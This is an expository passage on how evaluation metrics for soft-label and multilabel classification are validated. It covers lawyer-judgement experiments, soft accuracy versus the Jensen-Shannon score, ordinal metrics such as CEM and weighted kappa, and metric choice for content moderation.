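Kurniawan and colleagues replaced the experiment in the final version, published in *Computational Linguistics* in March 2026. In the new experiment, lawyers compared the predictions of two training methods for the same text. The 13 methods form 78 pairs, and each pair received about eight judgements for each language model, covering three or four texts. In total, 18 lawyers made about 1,200 judgements.

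The rank centrality algorithm turned the judgements into a score for each method. It models a visitor who moves from method to method and is more likely to move to one that beat the current method. A method's score is the share of time the visitor spends there. With only two methods, one that wins 75% of the comparisons would score 0.75. Beating a strong method raises a score more than beating a weak one, because the visitor is at the strong method more often.

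The table gives each metric's correlation with the human scores in both experiments. The numbers in brackets are p-values.

| Metric | Preprint, both models together | Published, RoBERTa | Published, LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard micro F1 | 0.442 | 0.787 (0.001) | 0.002 (0.984) |
| Hard macro F1 | 0.318 | 0.774 (0.005) | 0.087 (0.776) |
| Entropy correlation | −0.196 | 0.339 (0.281) | 0.125 (0.689) |
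| Jensen-Shannon score | 0.692 | 0.674 (0.005) | 0.539 (0.070) |
| Soft micro F1 | 0.611 | 0.804 (0.001) | 0.343 (0.249) |
| Soft macro F1 | 0.291 | 0.753 (0.006) | 0.213 (0.488) |

For RoBERTa, the Jensen-Shannon score ranked fifth out of six, although Kurniawan and colleagues write that it and soft micro F1 consistently have the strongest correlations. Soft micro F1 came first, but its lead over hard micro F1 was only 0.017, so a researcher who evaluated RoBERTa on majority votes would have agreed with the lawyers almost as well as one who used the full vote shares.

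With LLaMA, no metric had a significant correlation. The strongest argument for the two recommended metrics is that they have the highest average correlations over both models, 0.61 for the Jensen-Shannon score and 0.57 for soft micro F1. Soft macro F1 is third at 0.48. The hard metrics did well on one model but failed on the other.

Each published correlation is computed from about 13 points, so the confidence intervals are even wider than in the preprint. For soft micro F1, the interval is about 0.45 to 0.94 with RoBERTa and −0.26 to 0.75 with LLaMA. For the Jensen-Shannon score, it is about 0.20 to 0.89 with RoBERTa and −0.02 to 0.84 with LLaMA.

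### How noisy the human ranking is

The human scores are uncertain. Each method took part in about 96 judgements per language model. Even if every judgement were independent and produced a winner, the method's share of wins would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The judgements weren't fully independent, because several lawyers often judged the same predictions.

The rankings of the training methods on the two language models are almost unrelated (rank correlation −0.07). Training on soft macro F1 came first with RoBERTa and last with LLaMA, while averaging separate predictors for each annotator came 12th with RoBERTa and third with LLaMA. The methods may work differently on a small model and a large one, but random variation could also explain much of the difference between the rankings.

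With LLaMA, the last-placed method scored 0.014 and the next one 0.050, while the other scores were between 0.054 and 0.130. One point that far from the rest can change a correlation a lot, as weak translation systems did at WMT. Kurniawan and colleagues don't report the correlations without that method.

In the same data, soft labelling and repeated labelling with LLaMA both clearly beat majority-vote training on all four soft metrics, but not on the two hard ones. The lawyers ranked soft labelling first, majority voting fourth and repeated labelling eighth, so their ranking agreed with the soft metrics about soft labelling but not about repeated labelling.

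### What the lawyers saw and what they judged

The lawyers didn't see everything that the metrics scored, because the interface hid any area of law with a probability of 0.1 or less. Suppose every lawyer says that a text is about housing, and a system gives housing a probability of 1 but also gives 0.09 to each of 20 irrelevant areas. The interface would show only housing, so the prediction would look perfect. Its soft micro F1, calculated from the full prediction, would be 0.53, because the small errors add up to 1.8. Hiding small probabilities makes the task manageable with 33 areas, but it means the lawyers couldn't take these errors into account.

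The lawyers also judged something different from what the metrics measure. A soft metric measures how well a prediction matches a group's votes, while each lawyer in the experiment gave a personal view of which distribution was more accurate. A lawyer who is sure that a case concerns only housing may prefer a prediction of 100% housing to one of 60%, even if 40% of the lawyer's colleagues would disagree. Averaging over lawyers doesn't necessarily fix this. If 60% of them are sure the case concerns only housing and vote for the 100% prediction, that prediction wins even though it describes the group badly.

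Lawyers gave their own answer first so that they would form an expectation before seeing the predictions. This ensures that they have read the text carefully, but it may also encourage them to prefer predictions that resemble their answer. An alternative would be to ask them to estimate how many of ten colleagues would choose each area, and to compare the predictions with those estimates.

This evidence all comes from one multilabel dataset. The dataset is private because it contains confidential requests for legal help, and some cases are so unusual that removing names wouldn't hide who was involved. Other researchers therefore can't repeat the analysis or try another metric on the same judgements. Kurniawan and colleagues acknowledge both limitations and say their findings may not extend to single-label tasks.

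The conclusion about entropy correlation should be equally limited, because the lawyers chose the more accurate distribution, which entropy correlation doesn't measure. Plank lists it among the soft metrics, and Kohli relies on it for a main result, partly because none of the models in that study was trained to maximize it. It can still show whether a system identifies the items that divide people, but the example with the reversed prediction shows why it should be used with another metric.

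### Why the Jensen-Shannon score is always at least as high

Kurniawan and colleagues prove that soft accuracy never exceeds the Jensen-Shannon score. Suppose the annotators' votes split evenly between two labels and a system predicts (0.2, 0.8). Soft accuracy is 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.70, while the Jensen-Shannon score is 0.93. They consider 0.93 misleading because it is close to the maximum score even though the prediction is off by 30 percentage points.

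Their proof uses a known inequality from information theory, which can be explained with a guessing game. A fair coin toss decides whether an answer is drawn from the distribution of real votes or from the predicted distribution. A player sees the answer and guesses which distribution it came from.

1. The player does best by naming the distribution that gives the answer the higher probability. This guess is wrong with probability ½ Σ min(p(k), q(k)), which is half the soft accuracy. In the example it is 0.35.
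2. The player's average remaining uncertainty, measured in bits, is 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence. This is the Jensen-Shannon score, 0.93 in the example.
3. For a choice between two possibilities, the uncertainty in bits is always at least twice the probability that the best guess is wrong. Both are 1 when the possibilities are equally likely, with the error doubled, and both are 0 when the answer is certain. In between, the uncertainty is higher.
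4. The Jensen-Shannon score is therefore at least twice half the soft accuracy, which is the soft accuracy itself.

This result concerns the size of the scores and doesn't show which metric ranks systems better. Soft accuracy and the Jensen-Shannon score usually rise and fall together, but they can rank systems differently. For the comment that nine out of ten people found offensive, System A has the higher soft accuracy (0.90 vs. 0.80), while System B has the higher Jensen-Shannon score (0.953 vs. 0.948).

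The gap between Jensen-Shannon and soft micro F1 scores is widest on data like the legal texts. Suppose all the lawyers choose only housing, and a system predicts zero for all 33 areas. It is right about 32 of them, so its Jensen-Shannon score is 32/33, or 0.97, while its soft micro F1 is 0. With majority-vote training, RoBERTa scored 0.985 on Jensen-Shannon and 0.645 on soft micro F1. A narrow range of scores doesn't lower a metric's correlation with human judgements, but it makes the scores hard to explain to someone outside the field.

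Kurniawan and colleagues recommend reporting both metrics, and choosing soft micro F1 when only one can be reported or when readers need to understand the number. They interpret a soft accuracy of 70% to mean that the model predicted 70% of the judgement distribution correctly. This is easy to understand, but it can make a poor system look good. If 70% of annotators say yes to an item, a system that answers 50% to everything has a soft accuracy of 80% on that item. Whichever metric is used, the score needs a simple baseline next to it.

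### Soft accuracy is Manhattan distance in another form

For any two numbers a and b, the smaller one is half of their sum minus half of their difference:

min(a, b) = ½(a + b) − ½|a − b|

For a single-label task, apply this to the vote share and the predicted share of every label, then add up the results for one item. The vote shares sum to 1 and so do the predicted shares, so the first part becomes ½(1 + 1) = 1. The second part becomes half the Manhattan distance. Averaging over all items gives

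soft accuracy = 1 − ½ × (average Manhattan distance)

*Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* uses this same average to compare models. System A's Manhattan distance of 0.2 becomes a soft accuracy of 0.9, and System B's 0.4 becomes 0.8. The formula works for any number of labels, as long as each distribution sums to one.

Soft accuracy and Manhattan distance therefore always rank systems identically on single-label tasks, both on each item and on average, so reporting both gives the same result twice. Soft accuracy is Manhattan distance, the metric that Rizzi and colleagues' checklist favored for two labels, reversed so that higher is better. Kurniawan and colleagues present soft accuracy as new to language technology and don't include Manhattan distance among the metrics they considered.

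Because of this identity, soft accuracy also has the strengths and weaknesses of Manhattan distance. It is symmetric and bounded, and a single confident mistake can't ruin a system's score. But it isn't a proper scoring rule, so it can reward overconfident predictions when only a few people label each item.

When Kurniawan and colleagues trained a small model to maximize soft accuracy on HS-Brexit, the dataset of tweets judged for hate speech, the model predicted a zero share of hate votes for every tweet. They attribute this to class imbalance. The imbalance may have this effect because maximizing soft accuracy means minimizing absolute error, and the best constant prediction for absolute error is the median. If more than half of the tweets received no hate votes, the median is zero, so a model that hasn't learned to tell the tweets apart minimizes its error by predicting zero for all of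 them.

Soft metrics were generally no better as training objectives than standard cross-entropy. In 23 of 26 comparisons, soft labelling and repeated labelling matched or beat the method trained directly on the metric used for scoring. Harju and Mesaros likewise found no significant advantage when they briefly tested the soft F-score as a training objective for sound detection. A metric that is reasonable for comparing finished systems can therefore still be a poor training objective.

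### Why the lawyers didn't test Manhattan distance

It would be tempting to count the lawyers' judgements as experimental support for Manhattan distance. The identity doesn't allow this, because the lawyers judged multilabel predictions. Applying the same algebra to soft micro F1 gives

soft micro F1 = 1 − Σ |P(i, k) − Q(i, k)| / Σ ( P(i, k) + Q(i, k) )

The numerator is still the total absolute error. In a single-label task the denominator is always 2N, so it can't affect the ranking. In a multilabel task the denominator includes the total of the system's own predictions, which differs between systems. A system that predicts more labels has a larger denominator, so the metric penalizes it less for the same error.

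Take the text that 80% of lawyers assigned to housing and 40% to neighborhood disputes. Two systems get housing exactly right but miss on the second area:

| Prediction for neighborhood disputes | Absolute error | Sum of all shares | Soft micro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| 85% | 0.45 | 2.85 | 0.84 |

The system with the larger error gets the better soft micro F1. The multilabel Manhattan distance that Leonardelli and colleagues adopted for the 2025 LeWiDi competition would rank the other system higher. This metric divides the error by the number of labels, which is the same for every system. With all 33 areas counted, the distance is 0.024 for the system with the smaller error and 0.027 for the one with the larger error.

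How often the two metrics disagree on whole test sets depends on how much the systems differ in the total number of areas they predict. If all the systems predict about as many areas per text as the lawyers chose, the denominators will be similar, and so will the rankings. Kurniawan and colleagues could check this without collecting new judgements by adding multilabel Manhattan distance to their table of correlations. Testing the metric on single-label tasks would require a new experiment.

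## What can data show about a metric without human judgements of outputs?

Human judgements are expensive, so researchers also use four tests that don't need them. They check how often a metric shows significant differences between systems, whether it ranks systems the same way on new data, whether it agrees with other metrics, and whether its score falls when they deliberately damage an output. The metric may still need correct labels or reference answers, but most datasets already include those.

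A bad metric can pass all four tests. Suppose someone scores chatbots by the number of words in their answers. If some chatbots consistently write longer answers than others, the scores will differ significantly between nearly all of them and rank them in the same order on any set of questions. The scores will also agree with those of other metrics that reward length, and they will fall whenever a researcher damages an answer by deleting a sentence.

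### Discriminative power

Researchers measure a metric's discriminative power by scoring several systems on the same items and running a significance test on every pair. Golbus, Aslam and Clarke (2013), in *Increasing evaluation sensitivity to diversity*, define it as the percentage of pairs that differ significantly. In *Offline Preference-Based Trajectory Evaluation* (2026), one metric separated 75% of system pairs on average and another 50%. *Rank-Deviation Quality* (2026) instead estimates how many search queries each metric needs to detect a difference. A metric with low discriminative power needs a larger test set to reach the same conclusion.

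The test doesn't show what the difference reflects. Someone who searches for "zeppelin" may want the band or the airship, so a good results page covers both. Researchers designed diversity metrics to reward this coverage, but the scores also rise when a page contains more relevant results. Golbus and colleagues cite an experiment in which the best diversification algorithms raised one such score, α-nDCG, from about 0.35 to 0.45. Deleting the irrelevant results, with no attempt at diversity, raised it to almost 0.6.

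Golbus and colleagues also created 50 artificial systems that returned only relevant results, in random order. Diversity metrics separated up to about 60% to 68% of the pairs of real systems, but almost ten times fewer of the artificial ones. The researchers take this as a sign that the metrics mostly measure relevance. The evidence is weakened by the fact that no artificial system was consistently more diverse than another, so even an ideal diversity metric should find few differences beyond the false alarms that any significance test produces. A fairer experiment would keep relevance constant and make some systems reliably more diverse than others.

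Discriminative power can also conflict with human preferences. Liu, Zhou and Wilson (2021), in *Meta-evaluation of Conversational Search Evaluation Metrics*, found that BERTScore, which compares meanings with a neural network, discriminated better than most metrics. But metrics of this type generally predicted users' preferences less well than metrics that count shared words.

### Ranking consistency

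Ranking consistency tests how stable a metric's ranking of systems is across different test topics. In *Evaluating Evaluation Measures for Ordinal Classification and Ordinal Quantification*, Sakai (2021) randomly splits the test topics in half 1,000 times and averages Kendall's tau between the system rankings from the two halves. Gao, Hu and colleagues applied the same stability test to correlation measures.

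A metric can rank systems consistently and still rank them wrongly. In the 2016 SemEval contest, systems rated tweets on a five-point scale from highly negative to highly positive. Mean absolute error, the average number of steps by which a prediction is off, had a consistency of 0.93, the fourth best of nine metrics. But the system it ranked first of 12 was a program that answered "neutral" to every tweet, an answer that is never more than two steps off. The contest's main metric, which averages the error separately for each true class so that rare classes count as much as common ones, ranked the same program tenth.

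### A measure derived from three properties

Rating tweets this way is an example of ordinal classification, in which the classes have an order but no agreed distances between them. Amigó, Mizzaro and colleagues (2020), in *An Effectiveness Metric for Ordinal Classification*, object to mean absolute error because it treats every step as equal. On a scale for reviewing papers, the step from "undecided" to "weak accept" may mean more or less than the step from "accept" to "strong accept". They want a metric to have three properties:

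- Ordinal invariance: renumbering the classes without changing their order doesn't change the score.
- Ordinal monotonicity: moving a prediction closer to the true class raises the score.
- Imbalance: a mistake on an item from a small class costs more than a similar mistake on an item from a large one.

Their Closeness Evaluation Measure (CEM) takes the distances from the data. Two classes are far apart if many items lie between them. When a system predicts class i and the true class is j, it earns

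prox(i, j) = −log₂( (half the items in class i + all items in the classes after i, up to and including j) / N )

Here N is the number of items, and the counts come from the true labels. CEM is a system's total divided by the total for perfect predictions.

If 10 of 100 tweets are negative, 60 neutral and 30 positive, calling a positive tweet "neutral" scores −log₂(0.60), or 0.74, under CEM, while calling it "positive" scores −log₂(0.15), or 2.74. A correct "negative" scores 4.32 because negative tweets are rare. Of the metrics that Amigó and colleagues examined, only CEM has all three properties, provided that no class is empty.

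They then tested it by its agreement with three established measures, each of which covers one aspect of the task. Accuracy covers exact matches, and Kendall's tau covers order. Mutual information, which measures how much a prediction reveals about the true class, gives extra weight to small classes. To compare two systems on all three at once, they use the unanimous improvement ratio:

UIR = (test cases where the first system is at least as good on every measure − test cases where the second is) / all test cases

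If the first system wins on all three measures in five of ten cases, the second does so in one, and the measures conflict in four, the ratio is (5 − 1)/10 = 0.4. A metric's "coverage" is the rank correlation between its score differences and these ratios over all pairs of systems.

Amigó and colleagues first made 50 synthetic systems by adding five kinds of error to correct labels at ten rates. Moving every label up by one class, for instance, keeps the order perfect but reduces accuracy to zero. CEM had a coverage of 0.91, against 0.89 for mean squared error, 0.84 for mean absolute error and 0.81 for accuracy. On six real datasets from Twitter contests, CEM came first on four and within 0.01 of first on the other two. Cohen's kappa scored higher than CEM on one dataset, with 0.97 against 0.96, but fell to 0.44 on another.

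### Sakai's objection

Sakai points out that a different set of reference measures could give a different winner. In his data on the 2016 tweets, the rankings by accuracy and by linear weighted kappa were almost unrelated (tau 0.03), while the ranking by CEM partly agreed with both (tau 0.36 with accuracy and 0.67 with weighted kappa). Partial agreement with each is an advantage when the reference measures conflict, so another metric might have won without accuracy in the set, although neither paper tested this.

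Agreement with chosen measures also cannot replace asking people. In an earlier study with Zhaohao Zeng, *Which Diversity Evaluation Measures Are Good?* (2019), Sakai had 15 people compare 1,127 pairs of search results pages. Rank-biased utility, a diversity metric that Amigó and other colleagues had introduced in a study of formal properties, matched people's diversity preferences less well than the best of the other metrics.

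For ordinal classification, Sakai compared nine metrics by consistency and discriminative power. They included linear weighted kappa, which Amigó and colleagues had left out of their experiment because its weights can vary:

κ = 1 − Σ |i − j| c(i, j) / Σ |i − j| e(i, j)

Here c(i, j) is the number of items of true class j that the system put in class i, and e(i, j) is the number expected by chance. Krippendorff's alpha for ordinal data has a similar form:

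α = 1 − Σ O(i, j) δ(i, j)² / Σ E(i, j) δ(i, j)²

O(i, j) is the number of items for which one of two different classes, i and j, is the true label and the other is the system's label, and E(i, j) is the number expected by chance. The distance δ(i, j) is the number of labels from class i to class j, with those in i and j themselves counted as half. Alpha therefore takes its distances from the data, as CEM does, but it counts the system's labels as well as the true ones.

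The table gives the consistency of seven of the nine metrics:

| Metric | 2016 (100 topics, 12 systems) | 2017 (125 topics, 20 systems) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear weighted kappa | 0.976 | 0.866 |
| Ordinal alpha | 0.962 | 0.910 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.929 | 0.869 |
| Mean absolute error, averaged over classes | 0.901 | 0.850 |
| Macro F1 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| CEM | 0.806 | 0.871 |
| Accuracy | 0.799 | 0.818 |

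CEM, accuracy and both versions of mean absolute error also had the lowest discriminative power. Sakai recommends weighted kappa as the main metric, unless the contest includes several programs that always give the same answer. Kappa gives every such program a score of zero, so it can't rank "always neutral" above "always highly negative". The 2017 contest had five of these programs, which probably explains kappa's lower consistency that year. In that situation he recommends alpha. (Gösgens and colleagues, who want uninformed guessers to get equal scores, might count this behavior in kappa's favor.)

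The two papers also report conflicting results on consistency. Amigó and colleagues found that CEM, accuracy and F-measure tied for the highest consistency, 0.57, while CEM and accuracy had the lowest average consistency in Sakai's experiments. Amigó and colleagues used three classes and compared rankings from individual topics or small parts of a dataset, whereas Sakai used five classes and averaged each ranking over as many as 63 topics. Consistency evidently depends on the data and the procedure as well as the metric, so a result from one contest may not hold in another.

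### What the disagreement turns on

A small example shows what is at stake. Using the same 100 tweets, suppose System C calls all ten negative tweets neutral and gets everything else right. System D finds every negative tweet but calls 20 of the neutral ones positive. The formulas give these scores:

| Metric | System C | System D | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (higher is better) | 0.90 | 0.80 | C |
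| Mean absolute error (lower is better) | 0.10 | 0.20 | C |
| Linear weighted kappa (higher is better) | 0.81 | 0.71 | C |
| Ordinal alpha (higher is better) | 0.90 | 0.70 | C |
| Mean absolute error, averaged over classes (lower is better) | 0.33 | 0.11 | D |
| CEM (higher is better) | 0.87 | 0.88 | D |

A company looking for complaints should choose D, because C would miss all of them, but one that wants to sort as many tweets as possible correctly should choose C. Both of Sakai's recommended metrics score C higher, so they would lead the first company to the wrong system despite their better consistency and discriminative power.

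The main question is how to set the penalties for different mistakes. CEM bases them on how common each class is, so nobody has to choose them, but frequency may be a poor guide to harm. Sakai doesn't consider equal steps a practical problem because users of weighted kappa can set their own weights. The company looking for complaints could count a negative tweet as three steps off if it is labeled neutral and four if it is labeled positive. D would then have the higher kappa, 0.77 to 0.58.

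### The same tests on soft labels

Sakai also tested metrics that compare predicted and actual distributions over ordered ratings, the situation for which the LeWiDi competition adopted Wasserstein distance. In his largest datasets, 22 systems predicted how people would rate 300 customer-service conversations on three five-point scales. His preferred metric is one he had proposed himself, Root Normalised Order-aware Divergence (RNOD). With p for the actual shares, q for the predicted ones and K classes,

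RNOD = √( D / (K − 1) ), where D is the average of Σ |i − j| (q(j) − p(j))² over the classes i that somebody chose

Its consistency and that of three familiar metrics were:

| Metric | Task accomplishment | Effectiveness | Customer satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNOD | 0.909 | 0.813 | 0.897 |
| Half the Manhattan distance | 0.882 | 0.819 | 0.870 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.879 | 0.842 | 0.901 |
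| Wasserstein distance, divided by K − 1 | 0.717 | 0.865 | 0.745 |

Wasserstein distance was the least consistent of six metrics on two scales and the most consistent on the third. It also had very low discriminative power on the same two scales. Sakai therefore suggests it as a secondary metric. (He writes that it doesn't assume equal steps between ratings, but this version does, since moving probability by one rating costs the same anywhere on the scale.)

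These results support using more test items with Wasserstein distance, but only weakly support abandoning it. Manhattan distance and Jensen-Shannon divergence did well on consistency even though both ignore the order of the ratings.

### Looking at the disputed cases

Two metrics can agree strongly overall because most comparisons are easy. In *Metrics also Disagree in the Low Scoring Range*, Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020) studied summaries of news articles that ranged from very bad to very good. On one dataset, BERTScore and ROUGE-2, which counts shared pairs of words, had a Kendall's tau of 0.66 over the whole range, but only 0.24 in the lowest third, 0.38 in the middle third and 0.33 in the top third. Developers usually compare systems of similar quality, so the lower figures are more relevant to them. Low agreement doesn't show which metric is right, and Bhandari and colleagues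 conclude that finding out requires human judgements.

The cases where metrics disagree can still show what each one rewards. In *Features of Disagreement Between Retrieval Effectiveness Measures*, Jones, Thomas and colleagues (2015) generated every possible pattern of relevant and irrelevant results in lists of up to ten, then compared about 32 million pairs of lists. Their metrics included average precision (AP) and discounted cumulative gain (DCG). For each relevant result, AP takes the share of results up to and including that one that are relevant. It then adds up these shares and divides by the number of relevant documents in the collection. DCG gives each relevant result 1/log₂(rank + 1) points.

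AP and DCG disagreed on only 1.32% of the pairs, so a correlation would make them look interchangeable. Here is a pair on which they disagree, with five relevant documents in the collection:

| Positions of the relevant results | AP | DCG |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 6 | 0.27 | 1.36 |
| 3, 4 and 5 | 0.29 | 1.32 |

The first list suits someone who wants one good answer immediately, and the second suits someone who wants to find as many as possible. Jones and colleagues found the same tendency throughout the disputed pairs. DCG gave the higher score to the list with the earliest relevant result in 72% of them, while AP did so in 4%. AP favored the list with more relevant results in 52%, compared with 22% for DCG. (The rest were ties.)

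A user of search metrics can act on this without knowing which metric is better in general. Jones and colleagues also suggest asking people to judge only the disputed pairs, which would save a lot of work because judgements on the other 98.68% can't help anyone choose between the two metrics. All the patterns in lists of ten occurred in real search results, but some are much more common than others, so the 1.32% isn't an estimate of how often the metrics disagree in practice.

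### Damaging outputs on purpose

In a controlled-damage test, researchers add a known defect to an output and check whether the score falls. The result is easy to interpret because the two versions differ in only one respect. However, the test covers only the defects its designers thought of, and it assumes that these make the output worse.

In *AD4EDU*, Psychias and Gao (October 2026) tested that assumption on audio descriptions, the short spoken passages that tell blind and low-vision students what is on a lecturer's slides. They compiled a standard of 45 rules and built 250 pairs of descriptions, each with one version that broke a rule. One defective version said "The cursor moves to them" instead of naming the centrioles in a diagram of a cell. Another added an invented measurement.

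Psychias and Gao's metric uses the language model GPT-5.5 to grade descriptions against the standard. It gave the two versions different overall scores in 72% of the pairs, and in 88.3% of those it scored the version without the defect higher. The character-overlap metric chrF did so in 61.2% of the pairs where its two scores differed. Psychias and Gao call their metric's accuracy an upper bound because the defects came from the same six categories that it grades.

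Four blind or low-vision people then listened to the same 250 pairs and 150 others, and chose the description they preferred in each pair. In the next table, the first column of figures shows how often the metric found the defect, and the second shows how often its score for that category matched a listener's choice. Both columns leave out ties.

| Type of defect | Metric found the defect | Metric matched listeners |
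|---|---|---|
| Not naming what the lecturer points to | 91.4% | 89.1% |
| Wrong terminology | 100% | 82.5% |
| Unsupported claims | 85.7% | 60.0% |
| Forbidden phrases such as "the slide shows" | 100% | 56.9% |
| Repeating what the lecturer said | 62.1% | 48.6% |
| Too long | 89.3% | 16.5% |

The damage test and the listeners' preferences agreed on the first two types of defect but conflicted sharply on length. The metric correctly identified descriptions that broke the length rule, but listeners usually preferred them. A researcher who had run only the damage test would have counted this result as a success. The overall comparison with chrF was also less favorable to the new metric. It matched three of the four listeners more often than chrF did, but not significantly, and it matched the fourth significantly less often (53.7% against 65.6%).

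The listeners' choices aren't a perfect standard either. They heard each description on its own, so a long one never drowned out the lecturer, though half of the available pauses in the lectures lasted no more than half a second. A listener who can't see the slide may also be unable to tell that a measurement is invented, but a metric should still penalize it. The four listeners often disagreed, with an alpha of only 0.14. On the 57 pairs where all four agreed, every metric that used a language model as a judge matched their choice more than 87% of the time.

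Researchers can also test a metric by making changes that shouldn't matter. Psychias and Gao altered spacing, punctuation, British or American spelling and the way numbers were written. Among the metrics they could recalculate, the winner changed in only 12 of 4,390 comparisons between descriptions. Most of the changes in score came from spelling and numbers, mainly because chrF compares individual characters. They did not check the metrics that rely on a language model, so the stability of those metrics under harmless edits remains unknown.

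## How should someone choose a metric for a given task?

Choosing a metric doesn't require every kind of test. Proofs cover every input and need no data, so they should come first. Experiments with people are expensive and make sense only for questions that proofs and existing data leave open. The table compares the main approaches, including metric elicitation, which infers a metric from a person's choices between classifiers.

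| Approach | What it can establish | Cost | How far the result extends | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof or counterexample | Whether a metric has a given property | Mathematical work, no data | Every possible input | The property doesn't matter for the task |
| Comparison with human judgements | Whether a metric predicts what people think of the outputs | Often hundreds or thousands of judgements | Similar systems, data and judges | Too few systems, or judges who answer a different question |
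| Tests on data without human judgements | Whether scores are stable, separate systems and fall when outputs get worse | Mostly computing time | Similar systems and data, and the defects tested | A metric passes but rewards the wrong thing |
| Metric elicitation | How a person weighs one kind of error against another | About 20 choices for a simple two-class metric | That person and that task | The person's preferences don't fit the assumed formula |

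No new dataset can overturn a proof that Manhattan distance can reward overconfidence when five people rate each item, but the proof matters only to users whom overconfidence would harm. An experiment can directly test whether a metric serves its purpose, for example by asking lawyers which prediction is more accurate. But when lawyers did this for the same training methods on two language models, the two rankings of methods from their answers were almost unrelated.

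*Selecting a classification performance measure* casts doubt on experimental comparisons between metrics. It argues that metrics measure different things, so a high correlation between two of them on some datasets can't show which one a user needs. This is a good objection to studies that only compare metrics with each other, but a weaker one to studies that compare a metric with an outcome somebody cares about, such as how many posts a platform wrongly removes.

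### How researchers justify their metrics

Opitz read the overview papers of 42 classification tasks from five years of SemEval, an annual series of language-technology competitions. Only ten papers gave a formula for their metric. Five made a sensible argument for it, and six made a weak one, such as pointing out that the classes were imbalanced. The other 31 gave no reason or used a phrase like "as is standard". (Opitz prints 10.9% for the sensible arguments, but no whole number of papers gives that figure, and five out of 42 is 11.9%.)

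Leaving out a metric's formula can hurt competitors, because two different metrics are called macro F1. One calculates F1 for each class and averages the results. The other averages precision and recall over the classes and then combines the two averages. Their scores can differ by as much as 0.5. In 2023, one team developed its system without realizing that the organizers were using a different version.

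Even a carefully chosen metric can leave room for argument about which system is best. The organizers of a 2017 contest on the sentiment of tweets ranked teams by macro recall, and two teams tied for first with 68.1%. One of them had recalls of 87.8%, 51.4% and 65.2% on the three classes. The fifth-place team had a macro recall of 66.9%, but its recalls were much more even, at 69.8%, 64.0% and 66.8%, and it had the highest accuracy of the top eight. Opitz suggests that this team's system might be the better choice for someone who doesn't know how common each sentiment will be. He recommends reporting several metrics, and declaring several winners when there is no strong case for any single metric.

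Published research has the same problem. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2024. Accuracy was the most common metric for two-class classifiers at two of the conferences, where more than half the papers used it. Proper scoring rules, which give the best expected score to the true probabilities, were rare at all three.

### A procedure

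A better way to choose has six steps:

1. State the decision that the score will inform, such as which classifier a platform will use to remove posts automatically.
2. List the properties a metric might have, and keep only those whose violation could change that decision.
3. Use proofs and counterexamples to eliminate metrics that lack an essential property.
4. Score real systems with the remaining metrics and check whether they choose different ones.
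5. If they do, collect human judgements on the cases that separate them.
6. Report the formula, the reasons for choosing it and any disagreement that remains.

The second step shortens most checklists considerably. A maximum score of 1 makes a metric easier to read, but it doesn't affect which of two classifiers ranks higher on the same data. *Selecting a classification performance measure* calls features like this structural and separates them from properties that the problem requires, such as reflecting how serious each error is.

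The same property can be useful for one decision and harmful for another. Prevalence invariance helps when comparing fraud detectors tested in countries with different fraud rates. But a bank deciding how many investigators to hire needs precision, which depends on the fraud rate. If a detector correctly classifies 99% of fraudulent transactions and 99% of legitimate ones, but only one transaction in 1,000 is fraudulent, 91% of the transactions it flags are legitimate.

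The fourth step can end the process early. If a team will use only one system and all the remaining metrics rank the same system first, the team doesn't need to know which metric is best.

### One moderation classifier, three uses

Suppose a platform is choosing between three classifiers that predict what share of people would object to a post. Five people have rated each post in its test set. Here are the predictions for six posts:

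| Raters who object | Classifier X | Classifier Y | Classifier Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 2 of 5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 1 of 5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 0 of 5 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

The platform could use the winner to remove posts automatically, to send disputed posts to human reviewers, or to estimate how many people would object to each post. Each use calls for a different metric, and here each metric picks a different classifier:

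| Use | Metric | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic removal | Average cost of the decisions (lower is better) | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Sending two posts to reviewers | Share of those posts that are disputed (higher is better) | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Estimating the share who object | Mean squared error (lower is better) | 0.045 | 0.083 | 0.010 |

Someone choosing by accuracy against the majority vote would pick Z, which scores 100% while the other two score 83%, but Z is the wrong choice for two of the three uses.

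### Automatic removal

For removal, only the final decision matters. Predictions of 0.9 and 1.0 have the same effect if the platform removes the post either way, so the metric should add up the harm from each decision.

Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, gives a simple way to do this. Let p be the share of raters who object. Leaving the post up costs p times the harm of a missed post, and removing it costs 1 − p times the harm of a wrongful removal. Removal is the better choice when p is above

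harm of a wrongful removal / (harm of a wrongful removal + harm of a missed post)

Suppose the platform considers a wrongful removal three times as bad as a missed post. The cut-off is then 3/(3 + 1), or 0.75. If four of five raters object to a post, the expected harm is 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 from removing it and 0.8 from leaving it up. Classifier X removes only this post and the one that every rater objects to, so it makes the best decision on all six posts. Z removes only the unanimous one, and Y removes nothing.

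Five raters per post are enough for this metric if the test set is large. The penalty for a decision changes linearly with p, so errors in the individual vote shares cancel out on average. However, the formula assumes that a rater who doesn't object counts against removal. Yadav acknowledges that this is a modeling choice, since a post that splits people evenly doesn't have a 50% chance of being objectively harmful.

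The result also depends on the cost ratio. X has the lowest average cost if a wrongful removal is between 1.5 and 4 times as bad as a missed post. At a ratio of 5, Z is better, since its average cost is 0.33 and X's is 0.37. A platform that isn't sure of its ratio should report this range instead of a single winner. Flores and colleagues also propose a version of the Brier score that averages only over the cost ratios a user considers plausible.

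### Sending disputed posts to reviewers

If reviewers can handle only a fixed number of posts, predictions should be judged by which posts they put first in the queue. In the example, the platform sends reviewers the two posts with predictions closest to 0.5, and it wants those to be the two on which raters split three to two. Y selects both, even though its mean squared error is the worst of the three. Most of that error comes from the post that four of five people object to, and it doesn't affect the queue.

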